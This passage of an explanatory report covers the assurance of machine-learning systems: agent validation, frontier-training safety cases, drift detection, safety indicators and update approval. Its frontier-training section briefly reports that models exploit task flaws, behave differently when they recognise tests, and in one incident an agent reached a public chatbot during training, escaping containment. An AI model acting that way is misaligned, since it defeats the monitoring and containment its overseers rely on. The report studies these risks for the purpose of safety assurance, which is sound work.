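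The practical answer is to assure the application instead. A system for medical advice doesn't need to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can block such requests and remove that hazard. They can find other hazards by asking how a careless or malicious person might behave in the same job. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have done this before releasing Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users. Within a day, users had taught Tay to produce racist messages.

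Some applications also have outputs that conventional software can check. Suppose a language model turns an air traffic controller's spoken instructions into a taxi route. A short program can verify that the taxiways connect and that the route stops before every runway the aircraft has no recorded clearance to cross. It can't verify that the controller asked for this route, and speech recognition can introduce errors. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, can insert phrases that nobody spoke, which according to Bloomfield and Rushby can produce wrong lists of prescribed drugs in medical records. Reading the route back to the controller would catch some errors, but people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely.

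### Validating agents

The problem grows when a model acts as an agent, choosing a series of steps and using other software to carry them out. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on how to validate such systems, and identified five assumptions of component testing that agents break:

- *Repeatability.* The same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions.
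- *Decomposition.* Failures often come from the way the model, its memory, its tools and other agents work together, so tests of the parts miss them.
- *Specification.* A goal such as "escalate appropriately" is incomplete and depends on context.
- *Environment.* Outside services, data and people change while the agent is working.
- *Time.* An agent's behaviour can drift as its memory and software change, so results from before release go out of date.

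Mirto and colleagues argue that engineers should judge whole sequences of actions in context. This matches the taxiing aircraft example, which counts each journey, rather than each frame, as one sample. It also makes evidence hard to gather, because demonstrating a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failure-free tasks. Those tasks must be independent and representative, and there is no agreed list of the conditions that an agent's tasks should represent.

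Of the 262 papers, 105 deal mainly with the agent's behaviour and only 14 with whether results stay valid over time. These counts show where researchers have published but not how good the methods are, because a single reviewer screened the papers and the study did not assess their quality. About 80% of the papers are from 2025 and 2026, so the field is very young.

### Safety cases for frontier training

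Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have started to adopt the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces it to safety-critical industries and examines what its foundations should be for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It does not count companies that build products on those systems as developers, but those companies know the application and are better placed to carry out the hazard analysis that a general-purpose model lacks.

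OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before a model is finished. The guidelines propose that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges with each increase in capability.

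According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover three areas, and exclude deployment inside or outside the company:

- *Alignment training* aims to make the model act as its developers intend. They should avoid rewarding it for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and clean the training data.
- *Containment* keeps the model inside an isolated computing environment, which engineers should attack repeatedly to find gaps.
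- *Monitoring* should detect harmful actions live and with high recall, alert a person on call, and pause the run before the actions cause harm.

These correspond closely to the parts of the taxiing case. Alignment training is fault prevention, recall is monitor coverage, and pausing the run is the fallback. Pausing is a good fallback because a stopped run takes no further actions, but the delay matters, as it does with the brakes. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. An agent can do a great deal in that time, so a safety case would have to justify the limit, as the taxiing team justifies its half-second.

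As with any monitor tested on induced errors, claims about recall depend on the test errors resembling natural ones. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines address this by having developers track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block the run. That is sensible, but it adds another detector whose coverage somebody has to establish. We also can't assume that containment will catch what the monitor misses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

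Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家 lists the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Giving each reviewer a veto is a strong rule, but all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model, whereas in aviation a regulator makes the equivalent decision. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts the proposal would be enough, but considers it far ahead of current practice if OpenAI implements it fully.

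OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the approach beyond training. It sets out layers of protection for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, but a more capable model could weaken several at once.

The company's next proposal partly addresses that possibility. InfoCom reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises. In the coverage formula, c would fall as the possible harm grew. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the levels. It would measure capability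 partly by how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's published scores come from internal code that outsiders cannot check.

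## Detecting drift in service and approving updates

A safety case describes a system and its surroundings at the time of approval. The taxiing network stays frozen after then, but the airports, weather and timetables can change. *Drift* is a change after release in the inputs a model receives or in the correct answers to them. It can raise a model's failure rate even when the model has not changed.

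### How a frozen model gets worse

Suppose the aircraft taxi only in dry daylight and on wet nights. The network makes a dangerous error on 1 journey in 10,000 in dry daylight and on 1 in 100 on wet nights. At approval, wet nights make up 5% of journeys, so the overall rate per journey is

0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻² ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴

The airline then moves its aircraft to a rainier airport with more evening flights, and wet nights rise to 30% of journeys:

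0.70 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.30 × 10⁻² ≈ 3 × 10⁻³

Dangerous errors are now five times as common. Naveed and colleagues call a change in the mix of inputs *data drift*. In *concept drift*, the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. For example, an airport may change which of a taxiway's two painted lines this type of aircraft must follow. The camera image stays the same, but the correct distance changes.

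Data drift and concept drift invalidate different evidence. After data drift, the error rates measured in each condition still hold, and engineers can recalculate the overall rate using how often each condition now occurs. Figures averaged over the old mix of conditions no longer apply, including the fleet's failure-free record and any prediction based on it. Concept drift also affects the error rates within individual conditions, so engineers have to relabel the affected recordings and test again.

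The evidence for the monitor may still hold, since glare and darkness don't affect a satellite receiver. But if the monitor and brakes still fail to handle one error in a thousand, five times as many errors will cause five times as many accidents. The brakes may also perform worse, because they now have to work on wet pavement more often.

Conventional software can also fail when its inputs change. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, had to store a horizontal speed too large for the number format. The code had worked on the older rocket's slower path. With conventional software, however, engineers can write down the range of speeds a program accepts and check a new use against it. If they have proved the program correct for every permitted input, a change in the mix of those inputs does no harm. The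 taxiing network already fails on some permitted inputs, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

When the correct answers are unavailable, engineers can monitor the inputs instead. An out-of-distribution monitor checks one frame at a time and may accept every frame from a wet night, because the training set included such frames. Engineers have to compare groups of journeys to discover that wet nights have become more common.

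The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to do this. Engineers choose one measurement per journey, such as the average brightness of its images, and collect it for n journeys from the approval tests and m recent ones. For each brightness b, let F(b) be the share of old journeys at or below b, and G(b) the share of recent ones. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F(b) − G(b)|

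If conditions have not changed, and both samples are large, D exceeds

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

only about 5% of the time. With 1,000 old journeys and 200 recent ones, this threshold is 0.105. Suppose every wet-night journey has a brightness below 60 and every daylight journey a brightness above it. The share of journeys below 60 has risen from 5% to 30%, so D is about 0.25 and the test raises an alarm.

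A smaller shift is easy to miss. If wet nights rise only to 10%, D is about 0.05, which is below the threshold even though the rate of dangerous errors has nearly doubled. It would take about 2,800 recent journeys for a gap that small to trigger an alarm.

Counting frames instead of journeys would cause false alarms. At 9,000 frames per journey, the threshold would fall to about 0.001, but frames from one journey are nearly identical, so the test would raise an alarm at any ordinary change in the weather. Testing many measurements also causes false alarms. With ten independent measurements tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm each week is 40% if the tests are weekly.

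An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean the network has become less safe. Brighter lamps at the airport could change the images without causing errors. Conversely, the test can't detect the change to the other painted line, because the images stay the same.

### Counting errors when the answers arrive late

Engineers can measure errors directly if the correct answers eventually arrive. Suppose the fleet makes 1,000 journeys a week, and engineers later compare the network's estimates with satellite recordings. They expect about 0.6 journeys a week with a dangerous error before the shift and about 3 after it. A *control chart* plots the weekly count and raises an alarm when it reaches a set limit. If λ is the expected count, the chance of exactly k errors in a week is

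e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

Adding up the chances of reaching each limit gives the average waiting times:

| Errors in a week that raise an alarm | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise to 30% wet nights | Time to detect a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| 3 | 44 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 307 weeks | 2.7 weeks | 40 weeks |

A limit of four is a good choice for the large shift but a poor one for the small shift. For the large shift, false alarms almost disappear and detection takes only about 10 days longer than with a limit of two. Any delay in obtaining the satellite recordings adds to these times. Even with a limit of three, the fleet makes about five dangerous errors before the alarm for the large shift, so the monitor and brakes have to keep the aircraft safe until then.

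Waiting for accidents would take too long to detect drift. The fleet taxis for 250 hours a week, so even if aircraft left the pavement five times per million hours, which is five times the target rate, it would take about 15 years on average for the first one to do so.

Safeguards can also distort the count. If the monitor brakes in time whenever the network goes wrong, the aircraft never leaves the pavement, so counting pavement departures makes the network look perfect. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses a similar problem in medicine. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors respond and prevent 20 of those cases, only 20 patients deteriorate. The share of alarms that look correct then falls from 40% to 20% because the alarms led to successful treatment, not because the model got worse.

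### Four hospital models that degraded

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds. It compared the models' performance in validation, in the first six months of use and afterwards.

AUROC, the main measure of ranking, is the chance that a model scores a patient who has the outcome higher than one who doesn't. The *calibration slope* measures whether the predicted risks are spread correctly. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

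| Model's task | AUROC: validation, then after month six | Slope: validation, first six months, afterwards | Delay before outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Risk from scans | 0.86, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

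In its first six months, the ward model ranked patients almost as well as in validation, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its slope had already dropped to 0.88. Staff who checked only the ranking would have noticed little. The model puts patients on an escalation list when their predicted risk passes a threshold, so errors in the predicted risks change who gets attention. For the later period, Kopanitsa also reports an intercept of −0.36, which shifts all the risks down. If the slope and intercept describe one fitted line, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% in that period had an actual risk of about 65%.

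The patients had not changed enough to account for the decline. The loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, than with patients' demographics. This is useful for monitoring because a hospital can count empty fields immediately, weeks before it knows all the outcomes.

The evidence comes from one organisation and shows an association but does not establish cause. Some of the initial fall may also have occurred because the validation data were easier than routine work, but that would not explain why all four slopes fell further after month six.

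Other models have stayed stable. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* used control charts to monitor a model that helps doctors decide when to order blood cultures. Its AUROC averaged 0.78 over a year, within the range of the original validations, and the charts showed no drift although COVID-19 rules and treatments kept changing. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and data set, but warns against treating this figure as the share of medical tools that will degrade.

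Drift can also be present from the first day of service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms and then on 9,266 new cases at 12 British sites. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system's decision threshold needed recalibration.

### Safety performance indicators

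A drift alarm is more useful if engineers know which part of the safety case it undermines. *Safety performance indicators* (SPIs) provide this link. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Johansson and Koopman's definition of an SPI as a metric, supported by data, with a threshold on the validity of a claim in the safety case. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless cars, has extensive requirements for SPIs.

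Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that must not hit pedestrians. A supporting claim might be that it stays at least one metre away from them. Breaking that limit harms nobody, but if one car does so often, its sensors may be dirty, and if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong. These breaches are a *leading* indicator because they give warning before an accident, whereas a count of collisions is a *lagging* indicator.

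For the taxiing aircraft, the indicators could include:

| Claim or assumption in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Wet nights are 5% of journeys | Share of wet nights among recent journeys | 8% |
| The network rarely makes dangerous errors | Journeys with an error, from satellite recordings | 3 in a week |
| The brakes slow the aircraft by at least 1 m/s² in the wet | Deceleration in routine wet stops | Any stop below 1.2 m/s² |
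| Needless stops are rare | Stops with no hazard found afterwards | 2 in 1,000 hours |

Indicators can also reveal changes that people make to the operation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* calls these *practical drift*, the gradual loosening of safeguards to get more work done. Its example, with illustrative numbers, is an aircraft that disengages its neural network when perception becomes unreliable. This safeguard worked in 24 of 32 development tests, or 75%. To get more aircraft through the runway, operators then let the network stay in control for longer, and the safeguard fails in 4 of 10 operations. Combining the two records gives

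(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

Once the estimated frequency of obscured markings is also updated, the calculated chance of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 1.5 times the approved baseline but still in the same official risk category. If the operators also delay emergency braking, it reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 15 times the baseline and beyond the accepted limit. The risk could rise this much without any aircraft leaving the runway, in which case accident records would not reveal the increase.

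The example also shows how hard it is to set thresholds with little data. Its indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 operations. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that limit and cause a false alarm in 47% of samples of 10 operations.

### Estimating performance in each situation

An overall figure can hide a weakness in a rare condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide the operating domain into situations, such as fog at dusk, and keep a separate estimate for each. After r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is

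(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The added numbers stop a tiny sample from producing an extreme result. For example, the test data had only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula estimates a success rate of 33% instead of zero, and the method marks the estimate as highly uncertain.

When the situation is uncertain, the method divides the evidence between the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance that a failure happened in rain and a 20% chance that it happened in dry weather, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. It then weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs, so engineers in the taxiing example could respond to an increase in wet nights by changing the weights.

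Herd and colleagues tested this on a network that detects people and vehicles in road images:

| Situation | People present | People detected | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The foggy sample is small, but a 95% interval for 5 successes out of 22 extends only from about 8% to 45%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. This assumes the 22 results are independent, but several of the people may have appeared in the same image.

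The method handles changes in the mix of situations better than changes in the failure rate within one situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a fixed failure rate in each situation and never discounts old evidence. Suppose the taxiing network makes 1 error in its first 10,000 journeys in some situation, after which the true rate jumps to 1%. After 1,000 more journeys and 10 more errors, the estimated error rate is only 0.11%, about a ninth of the true one. Giving old journeys less weight would correct the estimate sooner, but it would also discount evidence that may still be valid. Herd and colleagues leave this change to future work, along with combining the estimates for several components.

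### Reopening the safety case

*Continuous assurance* extends the safety case over the system's whole life. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching machine-readable tags to the safety case's claims. A tag can specify which monitor checks an assumption, the minimum confidence the claim needs, and the resources needed to produce its evidence again. If a monitor detects a violation, or confidence falls below a threshold such as 95%, the software reopens the claim. After an update, engineers classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain, and plan new proofs, simulations or reviews.

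So far they have built only the part used before release, which they demonstrated on a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store. Their tool rewrites parts of the safety argument when certain verification results change. This could prevent the common clerical failure of changing a system without updating its safety argument. It would not reduce the work of gathering new evidence, though. If drift reopens the claim that the taxiing network errs at most once in 10,000 hours, someone still has to collect 30,000 error-free hours.

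### Why retraining can break what worked

Retraining isn't always the right response to drift. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting a technical error in the data supply sometimes restores performance. If a new form has stopped vital signs from reaching the ward model, the hospital should fix the form. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining only after investigating the cause, and keeping a plan for returning to the old version.

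A programmer who corrects the braking rule can see which lines changed and which other parts use them, but retraining a network on wet-night images can change every weight, including those it uses in daylight. Suppose engineers replay 10,000 recorded journeys, 30% of them on wet nights, and the old network makes dangerous errors on 31 and the new one on 20. Despite the lower total, the new network may have introduced 10 errors while fixing 21 old ones. If all 10 are among the 7,000 journeys in dry daylight, the error rate there has risen to 1.4 × 10⁻³, 14 times its old value.

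Engineers therefore need to compare the versions on each journey and in each condition. By the 3/r rule, they need 30,000 daylight journeys without an error to show that the daylight error rate is still below 10⁻⁴. They can reuse old recordings if they haven't used them to train or choose the new network.

Replaying recordings tests the network's estimates but not the closed loop, because the recordings show what the camera saw while the old network was steering. *Shadow mode*, in which the new network runs on the aircraft without controlling it, has the same limitation. The engineers still need trials with the new network in control, either in a simulator or on a closed taxiway.

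The update can also affect the monitor. A monitor that checks the network's internal values must be rebuilt and retested, because retraining changes what those values mean. The satellite monitor can stay as it is, which is an advantage of keeping it independent.

### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers obtain approval for some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and assess their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. After approval, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

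For the sepsis model, a plan might allow recalibration every three months. The manufacturer would fit a new slope and intercept to recent cases, and release them only if the corrected risks were accurate on separate cases in every ward. This is fairly easy to check, because a positive slope doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk. Full retraining would need much broader tests, since it can change the ranking.

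With a plan, the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before seeing the results, and patients don't have to wait months for a routine correction. But the manufacturer applies the test itself, so a weak criterion could let through many bad updates. A plan also can't cover a change nobody foresaw. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

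Aviation has no established equivalent for retraining. Regulators divide design changes into minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major ones, which need fuller approval. DO-178C requires developers to analyse a software change and repeat the affected verification. It is hard to argue that retraining leaves any of a network's behaviour unaffected, so developers may have to repeat nearly all the tests. The draft standard ED-324 doesn't resolve this problem, because it covers only models that developers train before release.

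Rules for updating car software depend on the country. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply, requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates and to assess whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and can generally release updates without prior federal approval, but the regulator can require a recall if an update proves unsafe.

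### Models that learn in service

A model that keeps learning could adapt to a rainy season while the developer of a frozen model was still collecting images. It could also adjust to an individual aircraft, such as one with a slightly crooked camera. Supporters can fairly point out that a frozen model's failure rate can still change, so refusing to update it also carries a risk.

The main objection to frequent updates is that evidence about a model applies only to the weights it was collected on. Suppose 100 aircraft taxi for eight hours a day and share a network that changes every night. Each version gets only 800 hours of use, so even a day without errors rules out only error rates above about one per 270 hours. If every aircraft learns separately, each version gets eight hours, and a day without errors rules out only rates above about one every three hours.

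Learning in service can also introduce faults. During a dry summer, the network may lose what it learned about wet nights. It also needs labels, and it will gradually learn any error in them, such as the one from the misplaced satellite receiver. Unless the aircraft saved them, the weights responsible for an incident may no longer exist when an engineer investigates it.

A guard makes approval more plausible, because a proof that the fallback can always recover doesn't depend on how the network learned. However, the figures in the safety case still depend on the network's error rate. If a day's use can establish only that the shared network errs less than once in 270 hours, the monitor and brakes may fail on at most 1 error in about 37,500 to meet the allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Demonstrating that takes about 112,500 induced errors, or 3,750 hours of trials at two minutes per error. These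 trials would be expensive but possible. Engineers wouldn't have to repeat them unless the guard changed or learning produced errors unlike those in the trials.

Developers can also limit the learning. They might let the aircraft adjust only a correction for the camera's angle, within a range they have tested in full, and return to the original value if the monitor intervenes too often. Or they can collect data from the whole fleet, retrain on the ground and release a new frozen version after the usual tests. The aircraft then can't adapt immediately, but the version that enters service is the one the engineers tested. For a network that steers, retraining on the ground is the only form of learning that the existing approval process can readily accommodate.
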